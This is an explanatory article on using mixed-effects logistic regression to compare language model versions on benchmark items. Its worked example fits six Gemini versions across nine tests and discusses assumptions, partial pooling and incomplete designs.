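# Mixed-effects logistic models for comparing language model versions on benchmark items

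## Right and wrong answers as data

A mixed-effects logistic model is a regression for outcomes with only two values, such as right or wrong answers. Educational testers use models of this kind to separate a person's ability from a question's difficulty, and psychologists who study language use them to keep the quirks of particular words from skewing their conclusions. AI evaluators use them to compare successive versions of a language model (the kind of system that runs a chatbot) on the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The regression estimates how much better one version does than another while accounting for large differences in difficulty between questions.

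Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue for such models partly because the fitted model also estimates each question's difficulty. In one worked case, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, all four affiliated with Google, gave six versions of Google's Gemini, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, 428 questions in nine tests. In the largest test, with 184 questions, the model picks the definition of a word, usually a rare one, from five options. Four tests of 18 questions each require the correct copy or reordering of a string of digits or letters, up to 1,600 characters long. Another test uses pictures with an essential part missing.

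### One row per answer

A *version* is one release of a language model. An *item* is one benchmark question, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A *test* is a named group of items meant to measure one ability, and a *run* is one attempt by one version at one item. Runs matter because a language model can answer the same question differently on another attempt.

The natural way to lay out the results is a grid with a row for each version and a column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calls this grid the response matrix. Regression software usually wants the same numbers in "long" form, with one row per answer. Here are two invented versions, A and B, on two invented tests of three items each:

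| Version | Test | Item | Run | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Words | w1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Words | w2 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Words | w3 | 1 | 0 |
| A | Pictures | p1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Pictures | p2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | Pictures | p3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Words | w1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Words | w2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Words | w3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Pictures | p1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Pictures | p2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Pictures | p3 | 1 | 0 |

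A second run of everything would add twelve rows, each with a 2 in the run column. Running six Gemini versions once on each of 428 items produces 2,568 rows.

If a version never attempted an item, the analyst leaves the row out, which is convenient but sometimes harmful. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding problems, has a grid of 72 models by 1,055 problems that is only 88.8% full, because the older models were tested only on the earlier problems. If the later problems are also harder, the newer models are tested on a harder set of problems.

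On benchmarks where the model acts as an agent, browsing the web or editing code, the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter treats the model and its scaffold (the surrounding software that gives it tools and handles errors) together as the thing being tested. If the scaffold changes between releases, the version column reflects that change as well as the change in the model.

### From percentages to log-odds

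Let *p* be the probability of a correct answer. The odds are *p*/(1−*p*), the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds (or logit) is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while 80% gives odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39, and 20% gives odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. A log-odds value *x* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1+e^(−*x*)).

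In the invented table, A is right on three items and wrong on three, so its odds are 1. B is right on four and wrong on two, so its odds are 2. The odds ratio of B to A is therefore 2, and the difference in log-odds is ln 2, or 0.69.

Fitting a straight line directly to accuracy can produce impossible predictions. If three successive versions score 70%, 82% and 94%, the line through them puts the fourth at 106%. The same thing happens with real data. *Introduction to Generalized Linear Mixed-effects Models*, a university course chapter, fits straight lines to the scores of people learning invented words over twelve blocks of practice, and some of the lines exceed 100%. Confidence intervals can also exceed 100%. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a perception study, gives the example of a mean accuracy of 90% with a confidence interval from 65% to 115%.

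Ordinary regression and analysis of variance (ANOVA, the standard comparison of group averages) also assume that the noise is equally large everywhere. For right/wrong answers it depends on *p*, since the variance of a single answer is *p*(1−*p*). On 100 independent items with the same *p*, the standard error is 5 percentage points at 50% accuracy and about 2.2 at 95%. The noise barely changes between 30% and 70%, so fitting a straight line causes few problems there, but it causes more near 0% and 100%. Researchers used to try to fix this by transforming the percentages before the ANOVA, but Jaeger (2008), in *Categorical data analysis*, showed that the usual transformation (the arcsine of the square root) can still produce spurious results.

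Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line on that scale always converts back to probabilities between 0 and 1. However, equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in accuracy. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises an accuracy of 50% to 73%, but raises 90% only to 96%. An analyst working in percentages would see a gain of 23 points on one test and 6 on another, and might conclude that the new version had improved mainly on the first, even though the two gains are identical in log-odds. Whether two improvements count as equal therefore depends on the scale. Neither scale is the true one, and a reader who cares about the number of failures left may well prefer percentages.

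The course chapter fits a plain logistic regression to children's attempts at spelling newly learned words. The log-odds of a correct spelling are −1.36 for words the children had only heard during training, and seeing the written word adds 0.53. This raises the probability of a correct spelling from about 20% to about 30%, an odds ratio of 1.70. Coefficients for language model versions can be interpreted the same way, with one version as the baseline and each other version's coefficient added to the baseline's log-odds.

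### Fixed versions, random items

Two answers to the same item resemble each other. In the invented table, both versions get w1 and w2 right and p3 wrong, presumably because w1 and w2 are easy and p3 is hard. The plain regression wrongly treats every row as a separate piece of evidence, so the model needs a way to represent the resemblance.

The model gives each item its own shift in log-odds, up for an easy item and down for a hard one. These shifts can be treated as fixed or random effects. A *fixed effect* is an unknown constant, with a separate coefficient for each named level. A *random effect* is a draw from a distribution, nearly always a normal distribution centred on zero, and the model mainly estimates the spread of that distribution. A *random intercept* for items is an item shift treated as a random effect.

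Versions A and B are fixed because the study compares them, and anyone repeating it would use them again. But someone repeating the study could reasonably write three other word questions, and w2 is of no interest in itself. The Gemini vocabulary test fits this description almost literally, since Galatzer-Levy and colleagues chose its words by weighted sampling from a word-frequency database. Their missing-part pictures, which they generated with an image model and edited in Photoshop, are a sample only in a looser sense because they did not come from a database of possible pictures.

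Tests are harder to classify as fixed or random effects. We can treat Words and Pictures as two named abilities, each with its own coefficient, or as two draws from the many tests someone might have written. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues treated their nine tests as draws.

Each item belongs to only one test, so items are *nested* in tests. Every version answers every item, so versions and items are *crossed*.

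### Clark's fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers treat the words in an experiment as fixed but draw conclusions about words in general. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, and times fifty people on twenty nouns and twenty verbs. Even a clear difference may hold only for those forty words, because the twenty nouns may happen to be ones that people recognise quickly. Recruiting five hundred more people does not help, because they all see the same words.

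Clark's remedy combined two analyses, one that averages over words and compares people and one that averages over people and compares words. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, either analysis alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. With the customary target of 5%, that means at least half of all experiments with no real effect would appear to show one. The combined test, in contrast, was very conservative when the words differed little from one another.

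Benchmark items carry the same risk. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 study, took 100 school mathematics problems, generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and reported that 25 language models did worse on the variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison for 20 of the models with a random intercept for each underlying problem. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still have done worse, since 100 underlying problems may be too few to reveal a modest drop. 5,000 questions built from 100 templates are therefore much weaker evidence than 5,000 unrelated questions.

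By then psycholinguists had replaced Clark's two-part test with a single model. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, gave people and words random effects at the same time and illustrated this with a small constructed table of reaction times. In one example, a person responds to a word in 466 milliseconds. After rounding, this equals the overall average of 522.2, minus 26.2 because the person is fast, minus 28.3 because the word is easy, and minus 2.0 of leftover noise. Only the 522.2 would apply to a new person and a new word. The model estimates how much people and words vary, and software calculates the individual adjustments afterwards.

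This version of the method was for continuous outcomes such as reaction times, so it did not cover right and wrong answers. In the same journal and year, Jaeger recommended a version that does, drawing on statistical work from 1993. Its general name is the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). It is "generalised" because the straight line describes the log-odds instead of the outcome itself, and "mixed" because it contains both fixed and random effects.

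### Rasch's model, with versions as the examinees

Educational testing had arrived at nearly the same formula by another road. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in which the log-odds that person *p* answers item *i* correctly is a plain sum:

log-odds = θ_p + β_i

Here θ_p is the person's ability and β_i is the item's easiness. Testers usually subtract the second term and call it difficulty. Someone with ability 1 answering an item of easiness −0.5 has log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance of a correct answer.

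De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011), in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*, showed how to fit such testing models with lme4, a general-purpose package for the statistics language R. In their description, the model adds the effects for the person and the item, converts the sum into a probability, and draws a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. Any testing model that fits this description is a GLMM, which excludes models that also let items differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak examinees, or that allow for guessing.

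Persons and items can each be fixed or random, which makes four possible Rasch models. School testing usually treats persons as random and items as fixed, which makes sense when thousands of pupils sit the same short exam. The example data in De Boeck and colleagues also have many more persons than items, with 316 respondents and 24 items. In a comparison of language model versions, the versions take the role of persons, and there are only six of them for 428 items. Six versions would give a poor estimate of how much a population varies, and it is hard to say what population Gemini 2.5 Pro would be randomly drawn from. We therefore treat versions as fixed and items as random. In lme4 this is `-1 + id + (1 | item)`, where `id` identifies the version and `-1` removes the shared baseline so that every version gets its own coefficient.

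Treating both versions and items as fixed effects avoids assuming a distribution for either, but De Boeck and colleagues point out that the resulting estimates are not consistent, meaning that more data need not bring them closer to the truth. Each new item adds another unknown, with only a handful of answers to estimate it from. In the invented table, the items on which A and B agree do not help distinguish them. Of the three that remain, only B is right on two and only A is right on one, for an odds ratio of 2. A fit with a free coefficient for every item gives 4. With two versions, the log-odds gap estimated this way is always double what it should be, however many items are added.

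Treating items as random avoids this but assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve. In school testing, the bell curve describes the pupils, whose place the model versions take here. Test authors do not always write questions that fit such a curve. In the Gemini memory tests, they deliberately increased the string lengths from 2 characters to 1,600, so they partly chose the spread of difficulty.

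## The model equation, applied to six Gemini versions

Fixed versions and random items already make up most of the model. A benchmark that consists of several tests needs one more random term, for the tests. Let *p* be the probability that version *v* correctly answers item *i*, which belongs to test *t*. The answer is a single draw with that chance of being right (a Bernoulli variable), and

log-odds of *p* = β_0 + β_v + u_t + w_i

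The intercept β_0 is the log-odds that the reference version answers correctly on an average item in an average test. β_v is the shift for version *v*, which is zero for the reference version. The term u_t is the ease of test *t* compared with an average test, so a hard test has a negative value. The term w_i is the ease of item *i* compared with the rest of its test. Both u_t and w_i are random intercepts, drawn independently from normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ²_test and σ²_item. Fixing the means at zero does not restrict the model, because β_0 includes any ease common to all the tests or items.

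With six versions, nine tests and 428 items, there are eight numbers to estimate: the intercept, five version shifts and two variances. The 437 individual shifts for tests and items are calculated afterwards.

The equation has no error term. In the earlier reaction-time example, 2.0 milliseconds of noise remained after the adjustments for person and word. Here the noise comes from the draw itself, and its variance is always *p*(1−*p*), so there is no separate noise variance to estimate. Ly, Christensen and colleagues' guide to the R package, *Fitting generalized linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, therefore treats the scale of the noise as fixed at 1 for data of this kind.

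### The formula in R

In lme4 the whole model fits on one line:

`glmer(correct ~ version + (1 | test) + (1 | item), family = binomial)`

By default, R includes an intercept and `binomial` uses the log-odds. A term such as `(1 | test)` gives every test its own random intercept (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2015, *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models Using lme4*). Unlike the earlier formula with `-1`, this one has a baseline, but the version effects are the same because adding the intercept to each version's shift from the baseline gives the earlier coefficients.

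Two details of the data file can change the model without warning. The `version` column has to hold categories. If an analyst codes the six versions as the numbers 0 to 5, R fits a single slope, which forces every release to improve on the last by the same amount. Item labels also have to be unique across the whole benchmark. If each test numbers its items from 1, R treats item 7 of the vocabulary test and item 7 of a memory test as the same question, with one shared difficulty. This is easy to catch because the printed output includes the number of items, which should be 428 for the Gemini data but would be 184, the length of the longest test, if labels were repeated. Writing `(1 | test/item)` avoids the problem. Bates and colleagues define it as shorthand for `(1 | test) + (1 | test:item)`, where the last term gives a separate intercept to each combination of test and item label.

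Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, used that shorthand to compare three older chatbots, Google's Bard and OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. They took 40 sentences, ten for each of four grammatical phenomena, and asked each chatbot ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct, for 1,200 judgments in all. Their formula was `accuracy ~ model + (1 | phenomenon/sentence)`, with phenomena in place of tests. Adding the chatbot term greatly improved the fit (χ²(2) = 104.40, where values above 6 are significant). ChatGPT-4's log-odds of a correct judgment were 1.72 higher than ChatGPT-3.5's, an odds ratio of about 5.6. Bard's were 0.27 higher than ChatGPT-3.5's, which was not significantly different.

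The test term accounts for hard and easy subjects, but the gain in precision comes from the question term, which accounts for both models answering the same questions. A hard subject lowers every model's score alike, so its effect largely cancels out of the comparison. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fitted the linear version of the model to the 0/1 scores of six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 14 subjects. With a random intercept for subject only, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points, about what one would expect if the two had answered different questions. Adding a random intercept for the question within its subject reduced the standard error to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from comparing the models question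 by question.

Mandujano Reyes treats the linear model as an approximation for right/wrong scores and recommends checking it against a logistic mixed model or a rank-based test. On the MMLU-Pro data, the linear analysis and the rank-based test agreed closely.

### Nine tests, six versions

The Gemini study began with an intelligence test for humans, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues adapted parts of it for six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the scores clustered near the top and bottom of the scale. Working-memory scores ranged from 139 to 150, where 150 is the maximum and the human average is 100. On perceptual reasoning, five of the six models scored below the first percentile of people. Scores this extreme leave little room to measure improvement in working memory and make it hard to tell the models apart on perceptual reasoning.

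They therefore wrote a harder set of nine tests, the AIQ Benchmark, and gave it to six Gemini versions. Six OpenAI models also took tests from it, but two cannot process images and so have no scores on the picture tests. The regression covers only the Gemini versions, which all have scores on every test.

The table gives the percentages of correct answers that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report for the nine tests. The bottom row pools them by converting each percentage back into a number of items.

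| Test | Items | Flash 1.5 | Pro 1.5 | Flash 2.5 | Pro 2.5 | Flash 3.0 | Pro 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 184 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Algebra in words | 39 | 46.2 | 61.5 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Matching digits | 18 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing digits | 18 | 38.9 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting digits | 18 | 61.1 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
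| Sorting digits and letters | 18 | 50.0 | 77.8 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pattern completion | 45 | 28.9 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| Algebra in pictures | 39 | 30.8 | 28.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 92.3 | 97.4 |
| Missing parts of pictures | 49 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 79.6 |
| All items | 428 | 66.4 | 71.5 | 82.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 | 94.9 |

Both algebra tests involve working out from a few balanced scales what would balance another one, with the scales described in words in one test and shown in pictures in the other. Vocabulary items make up 43% of the total, and even the oldest version gets nearly all of those right, so the pooled row overstates how well the early versions do on most of the tests.

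Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe no repeated runs, and their percentages are consistent with a single attempt per item. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of items (95.7% of 184 is 176), whereas averages over several runs would usually leave fractions. Version 3.1 Pro failed 22 items, and with one attempt at each, we can't tell whether it would fail them every time or failed some by chance.

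### The fitted coefficients

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues fitted the model in lme4 with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference version. They call the version variable an "ordinal factor", which by default would make R fit a set of trends across the ordered versions. Their results, however, are ordinary comparisons with the baseline:

| Version | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio against 1.5 Flash | 95% confidence interval |
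|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.09 to 2.57 |
| 2.5 Flash | 1.69 | 0.24 | 5.44 | 3.40 to 8.70 |
| 2.5 Pro | 2.32 | 0.26 | 10.22 | 6.15 to 16.97 |
| 3.0 Flash | 3.47 | 0.31 | 31.97 | 17.40 to 58.75 |
| 3.1 Pro | 3.95 | 0.34 | 51.92 | 26.59 to 101.38 |

The intercept is 0.56, with a standard error of 0.57. The estimated variance is 2.56 for tests and 3.37 for items.

The odds ratio is *e* raised to the coefficient, and *e*^3.95 is about 52. Applying the same conversion to 3.95 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives the confidence interval. All five versions differ significantly from 1.5 Flash, and 1.5 Pro has the largest p-value (*p* = .018). The odds ratio of 51.92 compares the two versions on the same item, and the pooled accuracies in the earlier table give a far smaller odds ratio.

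The intercept has the largest standard error, 0.57, even though 1.5 Flash answered as many items as every other version. This is because the intercept refers to an average test, and there are only nine tests to average over. Variation among tests alone gives a standard error of √(2.56/9), or 0.53, which is nearly all of the 0.57. Most of this uncertainty doesn't affect the version shifts, because every version took the same nine tests. The study therefore estimates the difference between two versions much more precisely than how well either would do on a typical test.

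Google announced general access to Gemini 4 Argon in October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and introduced Gemini 4 Neon in November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Adding either of these newer models to the comparison would mean running it on the same 428 items and estimating one more coefficient. There would be little improvement left to measure, though, since a model that made half as many mistakes as 3.1 Pro would answer only a net 11 more items correctly. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also doubt that the benchmark is sensitive enough for future generations.

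### Predictions by hand

For an average item in an average test, u_t and w_i are both zero. The log-odds of a correct answer from 1.5 Flash are then the intercept, 0.56, which converts to a probability of 1/(1+e^(−0.56)), or 64%. For 3.1 Pro, the log-odds are 0.56 + 3.95 = 4.51, giving a probability of 99%.

Now take an item one standard deviation harder than average. The standard deviation is the square root of the item variance, √3.37 = 1.84, so w_i is −1.84. The log-odds fall to 0.56 − 1.84 = −1.28 for 1.5 Flash, a 22% chance, and to 4.51 − 1.84 = 2.67 for 3.1 Pro, a 94% chance. If the test is also one standard deviation harder than average, subtract another √2.56 = 1.60. This leaves 1.5 Flash at −2.88, or 5%, and 3.1 Pro at 1.07, or 74%. The same sums for all six versions give:

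| Version | Average item, average test | Harder item, average test | Harder item, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 64% | 22% | 5% |
| 1.5 Pro | 75% | 32% | 9% |
| 2.5 Flash | 90% | 60% | 23% |
| 2.5 Pro | 95% | 74% | 36% |
| 3.0 Flash | 98% | 90% | 64% |
| 3.1 Pro | 99% | 94% | 74% |

The shift of 3.95 is the same in every column, but it changes the probability of a correct answer by 35 percentage points on the average item and 72 on the harder one. The 5% in the last column is unrealistically low for a multiple-choice question with five options, because blind guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

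Because versions and difficulties share one scale, we can also express a version's improvement as an amount of difficulty. One standard deviation of item difficulty plus one of test difficulty is 3.44, almost exactly the shift for 3.0 Flash (3.47). So 3.0 Flash does about as well on a hard item in a hard test as 1.5 Flash does on an average item in an average test, and both entries in the table are 64%. This comparison seems easier to grasp than an odds ratio of 32.

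Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that successive versions brought "progressively larger performance gains" and a "near-exponential increase in the odds" of a correct answer. Exponential growth in the odds means equal steps in log-odds, but the steps between versions are 0.52, 1.17, 0.63, 1.15 and 0.48. The total gain over 1.5 Flash increases with each version, as it must whenever each version beats the one before, but the steps do not get steadily larger. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line of models, and Pro is the more capable one. Each move from a Flash to the following Pro adds about half a unit, while each move from a Pro to the next generation's Flash adds more than one. Six versions are too few to draw firm conclusions from this alternating pattern, but it fits the numbers better than a smooth exponential does.

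They also credit the gains to improvements in architecture and training. The regression has no term for either, only the version names, so it can estimate how much better 3.1 Pro performs but not why.

### Assumptions in the equation

The equation assumes that answers are independent given the test, item and version effects, that the test and item effects are normally distributed, and that each version's shift is the same for every test and item.

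Educational testers call the independence assumption local independence. De Boeck and colleagues describe it as basic to their models but not always true. Their example is a questionnaire on verbal aggression that asks people whether they would *want* to curse in a frustrating situation and whether they actually *would*. Someone's answer to one question may well affect their answer to the other, and De Boeck and colleagues show how to add a term for this. Similar dependence may exist between the Gemini benchmark's two algebra tests, which Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built as counterparts. If a word puzzle has a matching picture puzzle, a version that solves one is probably more likely to solve the other, and the equation has no term for such pairs.

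Repeated runs make the assumption even less plausible. ChatGPT-4 gave its less common answer to a sentence only about once in ten attempts, so its ten judgments of a sentence were mostly the same. Dentella and colleagues' formula has a term for how hard each sentence is across all three chatbots, but none for how hard it is for a particular chatbot, so it treats the repeats as more or less independent evidence. When they kept only the majority answer to each sentence, the test statistic for differences between chatbots fell from 104.40 to 10.51, which is still significant and probably a fairer measure of the evidence. Adding `(1 | model:sentence)` to the formula would have let them keep all 1,200 judgments and still account for the repetition.

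A normal distribution may not describe the nine Gemini tests well. In log-odds, the raw accuracies of 1.5 Flash fall between −0.90 and 0.69 on eight of the tests but reach 3.09 on vocabulary. The variance of the nine values is 1.44, but only 0.32 without vocabulary. These figures are rougher than the model's estimate of 2.56, which uses all six versions and allows for item difficulty, but they suggest that a single test accounts for much of the apparent spread. If so, "one standard deviation harder" does not describe a typical difference between two of these tests.

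The equation also gives items the same spread of difficulty in every test. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that accuracy fell along the planned order of difficulty in eight of the tests but not in vocabulary, where the rarer words were about as easy as the common ones. The variance of 3.37 is thus a compromise between tests whose spreads may differ a good deal. An analyst can instead let the spread vary between groups of items. De Boeck and colleagues did this for the aggression questionnaire and estimated an item variance of 0.04 for the questions about wanting and 0.21 for those about doing.

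The most important assumption is probably that each version has a single shift, so a version that is ahead of another on one item is ahead on every item by the same amount in log-odds. Testers have long known that groups of people can violate this assumption, which they call differential item functioning. In the aggression data, among men and women with the same overall tendency to verbal aggression, the men's log-odds of saying yes were 1.0 higher on eight questions about actually cursing or scolding (an odds ratio of 2.7).

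Language models break the rule too. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers. Rasch's equation would therefore put them nearly level on every item, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug on logical deductions about three objects. Letting some items separate strong and weak models more sharply than others would not explain this, because the stronger model would still be ahead on every item. Luo and colleagues instead place models and items on a two-dimensional map and subtract the distance between a model and an item from the log-odds of a correct answer, so that each model does relatively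 well on the items near it.

Dentella and colleagues checked for one kind of unequal shift, whether the differences between the chatbots changed from grammatical to ungrammatical sentences. Adding this to the regression gave no significant improvement (*p* = .11). Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report no such check, although their main conclusion is that Gemini's abilities grew unevenly, faster in language than in vision. Their evidence for this comes from the raw accuracies. Their regression cannot test that conclusion because it gives each version one shift for all nine tests. Replacing `(1 | test)` with `(version | test)` would let the version shifts differ between tests, but would require estimating 21 variances and covariances from nine tests.

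## What the random intercepts adjust for

The six versions that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues compared all answered the same 428 items, so the raw accuracies were not unfair to any of them. The researchers describe their Gemini coefficients as the improvement that remains after "controlling for inherent test- and item-level difficulty", which sounds like a correction for unfairness. In data like these, however, the random intercepts change the scale and precision of the comparison. They correct for difficulty only when versions answer different items.

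### Nested items, crossed versions

Items are nested in tests, and versions are crossed with both. *Models With Multiple Random-effects Terms*, a chapter of JuliaStats' software documentation, calls two factors completely crossed if every combination occurs at least once, as in the Gemini study, and partially crossed if only some do. Its example of partial crossing is 73,421 ratings of 1,128 lecturers by 2,972 students in Zürich, which cover at most about 2% of the possible student-lecturer pairs. The LiveCodeBench grid is also partially crossed, with 88.8% of its cells filled.

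The formula in R is the same for all these arrangements, because the software infers the arrangement from the labels. If tests reuse item labels, the software treats items with the same label as one item unless the formula combines the two labels as `test:item`. With the Gemini data, this mistake might produce believable results, because most of the tests run from easy items to hard ones. Item 1 is easy nearly everywhere, and item 18 is the longest string in all four memory tests. A model with one intercept per item number would capture this ordering and estimate some item variance, but it would miss most of the differences between individual items.

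### Shares of the variance

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues call their variances of 2.56 for tests and 3.37 for items substantial, but a variance in squared log-odds is hard to judge without something to compare it to. The usual comparison imagines a hidden continuous score behind each answer. The score is the log-odds from the model equation plus a random draw from the standard logistic distribution, and the answer is right if the total is above zero. This gives exactly the same probabilities as the original equation. The logistic draw has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, which serves as the residual variance:

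| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 2.56 | 28% |
| Item within test | 3.37 | 37% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 36% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They describe the answers of any one version, since the differences between versions are fixed effects and are not included in the total of 9.22. On this hidden scale, 28% is also the correlation between answers to two items from the same test, and the correlation between two answers to the same item is 64%.

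The residual variance of 3.29 is a property of the logistic distribution, not an estimate from the Gemini answers. It would be 3.29 even if every version gave the same answers each time it was tested, so the residual share does not measure how much of performance is due to luck. The residual also includes any tendency of particular versions to do well on particular items, which the equation leaves out.

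Medical researchers use the same formula for trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns against using the result to plan sample sizes, because it is not the correlation between the yes/no outcomes. Mandujano Reyes notes that the correlation between 0/1 scores is smaller. In the fitted Gemini model, the same 28% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 between the scores of 1.5 Flash on two items from the same test, and only about 0.10 for 3.1 Pro, which gets nearly everything right.

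The hidden score may also not exist. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion for sample size calculations* cites a suggestion that the formula suits only outcomes with an underlying continuous quantity. Such a quantity is plausible for copying a long string, where a version can be nearly right, but less plausible for knowing what a rare word means.

### An item that every version fails

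If each item had its own fixed coefficient, the coefficient for an item that all six versions fail would have no best estimate. Lowering it always makes six failures more likely, so the software would keep lowering it towards minus infinity.

A random intercept gives a finite answer because the normal distribution makes extreme values unlikely. The estimate is a compromise between the six failures and the prior expectation that items are near the average. For an item in an average test, it is the value of *w* that satisfies

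*w* = −3.37 × (sum of the six predicted probabilities of a correct answer)

where the probabilities themselves depend on *w*. With the Gemini coefficients, the solution is about −4.4, or 2.4 standard deviations below average. De Boeck and colleagues explain that lme4's `ranef` function returns estimates of this kind, which statisticians call conditional modes.

At an estimated intercept of −4.4, 1.5 Flash has a 2% chance of solving the item and 3.1 Pro has a 53% chance. The chance for 3.1 Pro is still 53% after it failed the item because a single failure is weak evidence against a version that rarely fails. If all six versions had failed the item ten times out of ten, the estimate would fall to about −6.7 and the chance for 3.1 Pro to about 10%. The estimate for an item that every version gets right moves much less, to about +1.1, because the model would predict six correct answers for most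 items anyway.

This pull towards the average is called partial pooling. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, describes it as falling between two extremes. If the variance of the random effects were infinite, each item's difficulty would be estimated separately, as it is with fixed effects, and if it were zero, all items would share one difficulty. The estimated variance of 3.37 determines how much the estimate for each Gemini item depends on the other items.

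Partial pooling helps predict how a new version will do on an item. The estimates are less suited to listing the hardest questions in a benchmark, because with only six answers per item the model shrinks the estimates strongly toward the mean. Within a test, it also gives the same estimate to every item that all six versions failed.

### When every version answers every item

Controlling for difficulty does not give a version extra credit for solving hard items when the design is complete, meaning every version answers every item equally often. The log-odds are the sum of a version part and a difficulty part, so the version coefficients affect the probability of the whole grid of answers only through two factors. One depends on each version's total number of correct answers, and the other treats all versions alike. The fitted coefficients therefore rank the versions by total correct, because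 if the version with the higher total had the lower coefficient, swapping the two coefficients would always fit the data better.

The model therefore always ranks versions by raw score. Two versions with the same total get the same coefficient, even if one solved the harder questions. The Gemini coefficients increase from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro in the same order as the pooled accuracies, and no values of the test and item variances could have changed that order.

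The random intercepts change the size of the odds ratios. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (Matthews and Badi, 2014) describes the same effect in medicine. Randomisation keeps a difference in means unbiased even if the analyst ignores how ill the patients were at the start, but an odds ratio can still shift when the analyst leaves out an important patient characteristic, however large the trial. A complete benchmark is even better balanced than a randomised trial because the versions answer the same items rather than similar ones. The odds ratio of 51.92 for 3.1 Pro can therefore be much larger than the one from the pooled accuracies without either being unfair to any version.

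The intercepts also change the precision of the comparison. In the MMLU-Pro comparison by Mandujano Reyes, accounting for which answers belonged to the same question raised the test statistic for differences between the models from 2.90 (*p* = .013) to 4.45 (*p* = .0005), although the six accuracies were the same in both analyses.

For a single model's score, grouping has the opposite effect. When questions come in clusters, such as several about one passage, a hard passage lowers the scores on many of them, and the usual standard error is too small. In simulations with 250 clusters, Mandujano Reyes found that the correct standard error was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the usual one, depending on how many questions each cluster had and how strongly they resembled each other.

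### When versions answer different items

The adjustment matters much more in an incomplete design. Suppose an older version took most of an easy test and a few items of a hard one, while a newer version did the reverse:

| | Easy test | Hard test | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 80 of 100 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| Newer version | 18 of 20 (90%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | 54 of 120 (45%) |

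The newer version is better on both tests, but its overall accuracy is 25 points lower because five-sixths of its questions were hard. The raw odds ratio, comparing the newer version with the older, is 0.35. Within each test it is 2.25, and a logistic regression with a fixed coefficient for each test gives exactly the same value.

A random intercept for the test also puts the versions in the right order, but it gives an odds ratio of only about 2. Partial pooling moves the estimates for the two tests slightly towards each other, so the model underestimates how much harder the second test is and attributes the rest of the difference to the newer version being worse. This error would shrink with more answers per test.

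The correction depends on overlap, which these data have because each version answered some items from both tests. If the older version had taken only the 100 easy items and the newer one only the 100 hard items, we could not tell a weak version from a hard test. A regression with fixed test coefficients would fail visibly because it could not estimate both effects. A regression with a random test intercept would run, estimate the test variance as zero, and report an odds ratio of 0.14 against the newer version, which is worse because it could be mistaken for a valid result.

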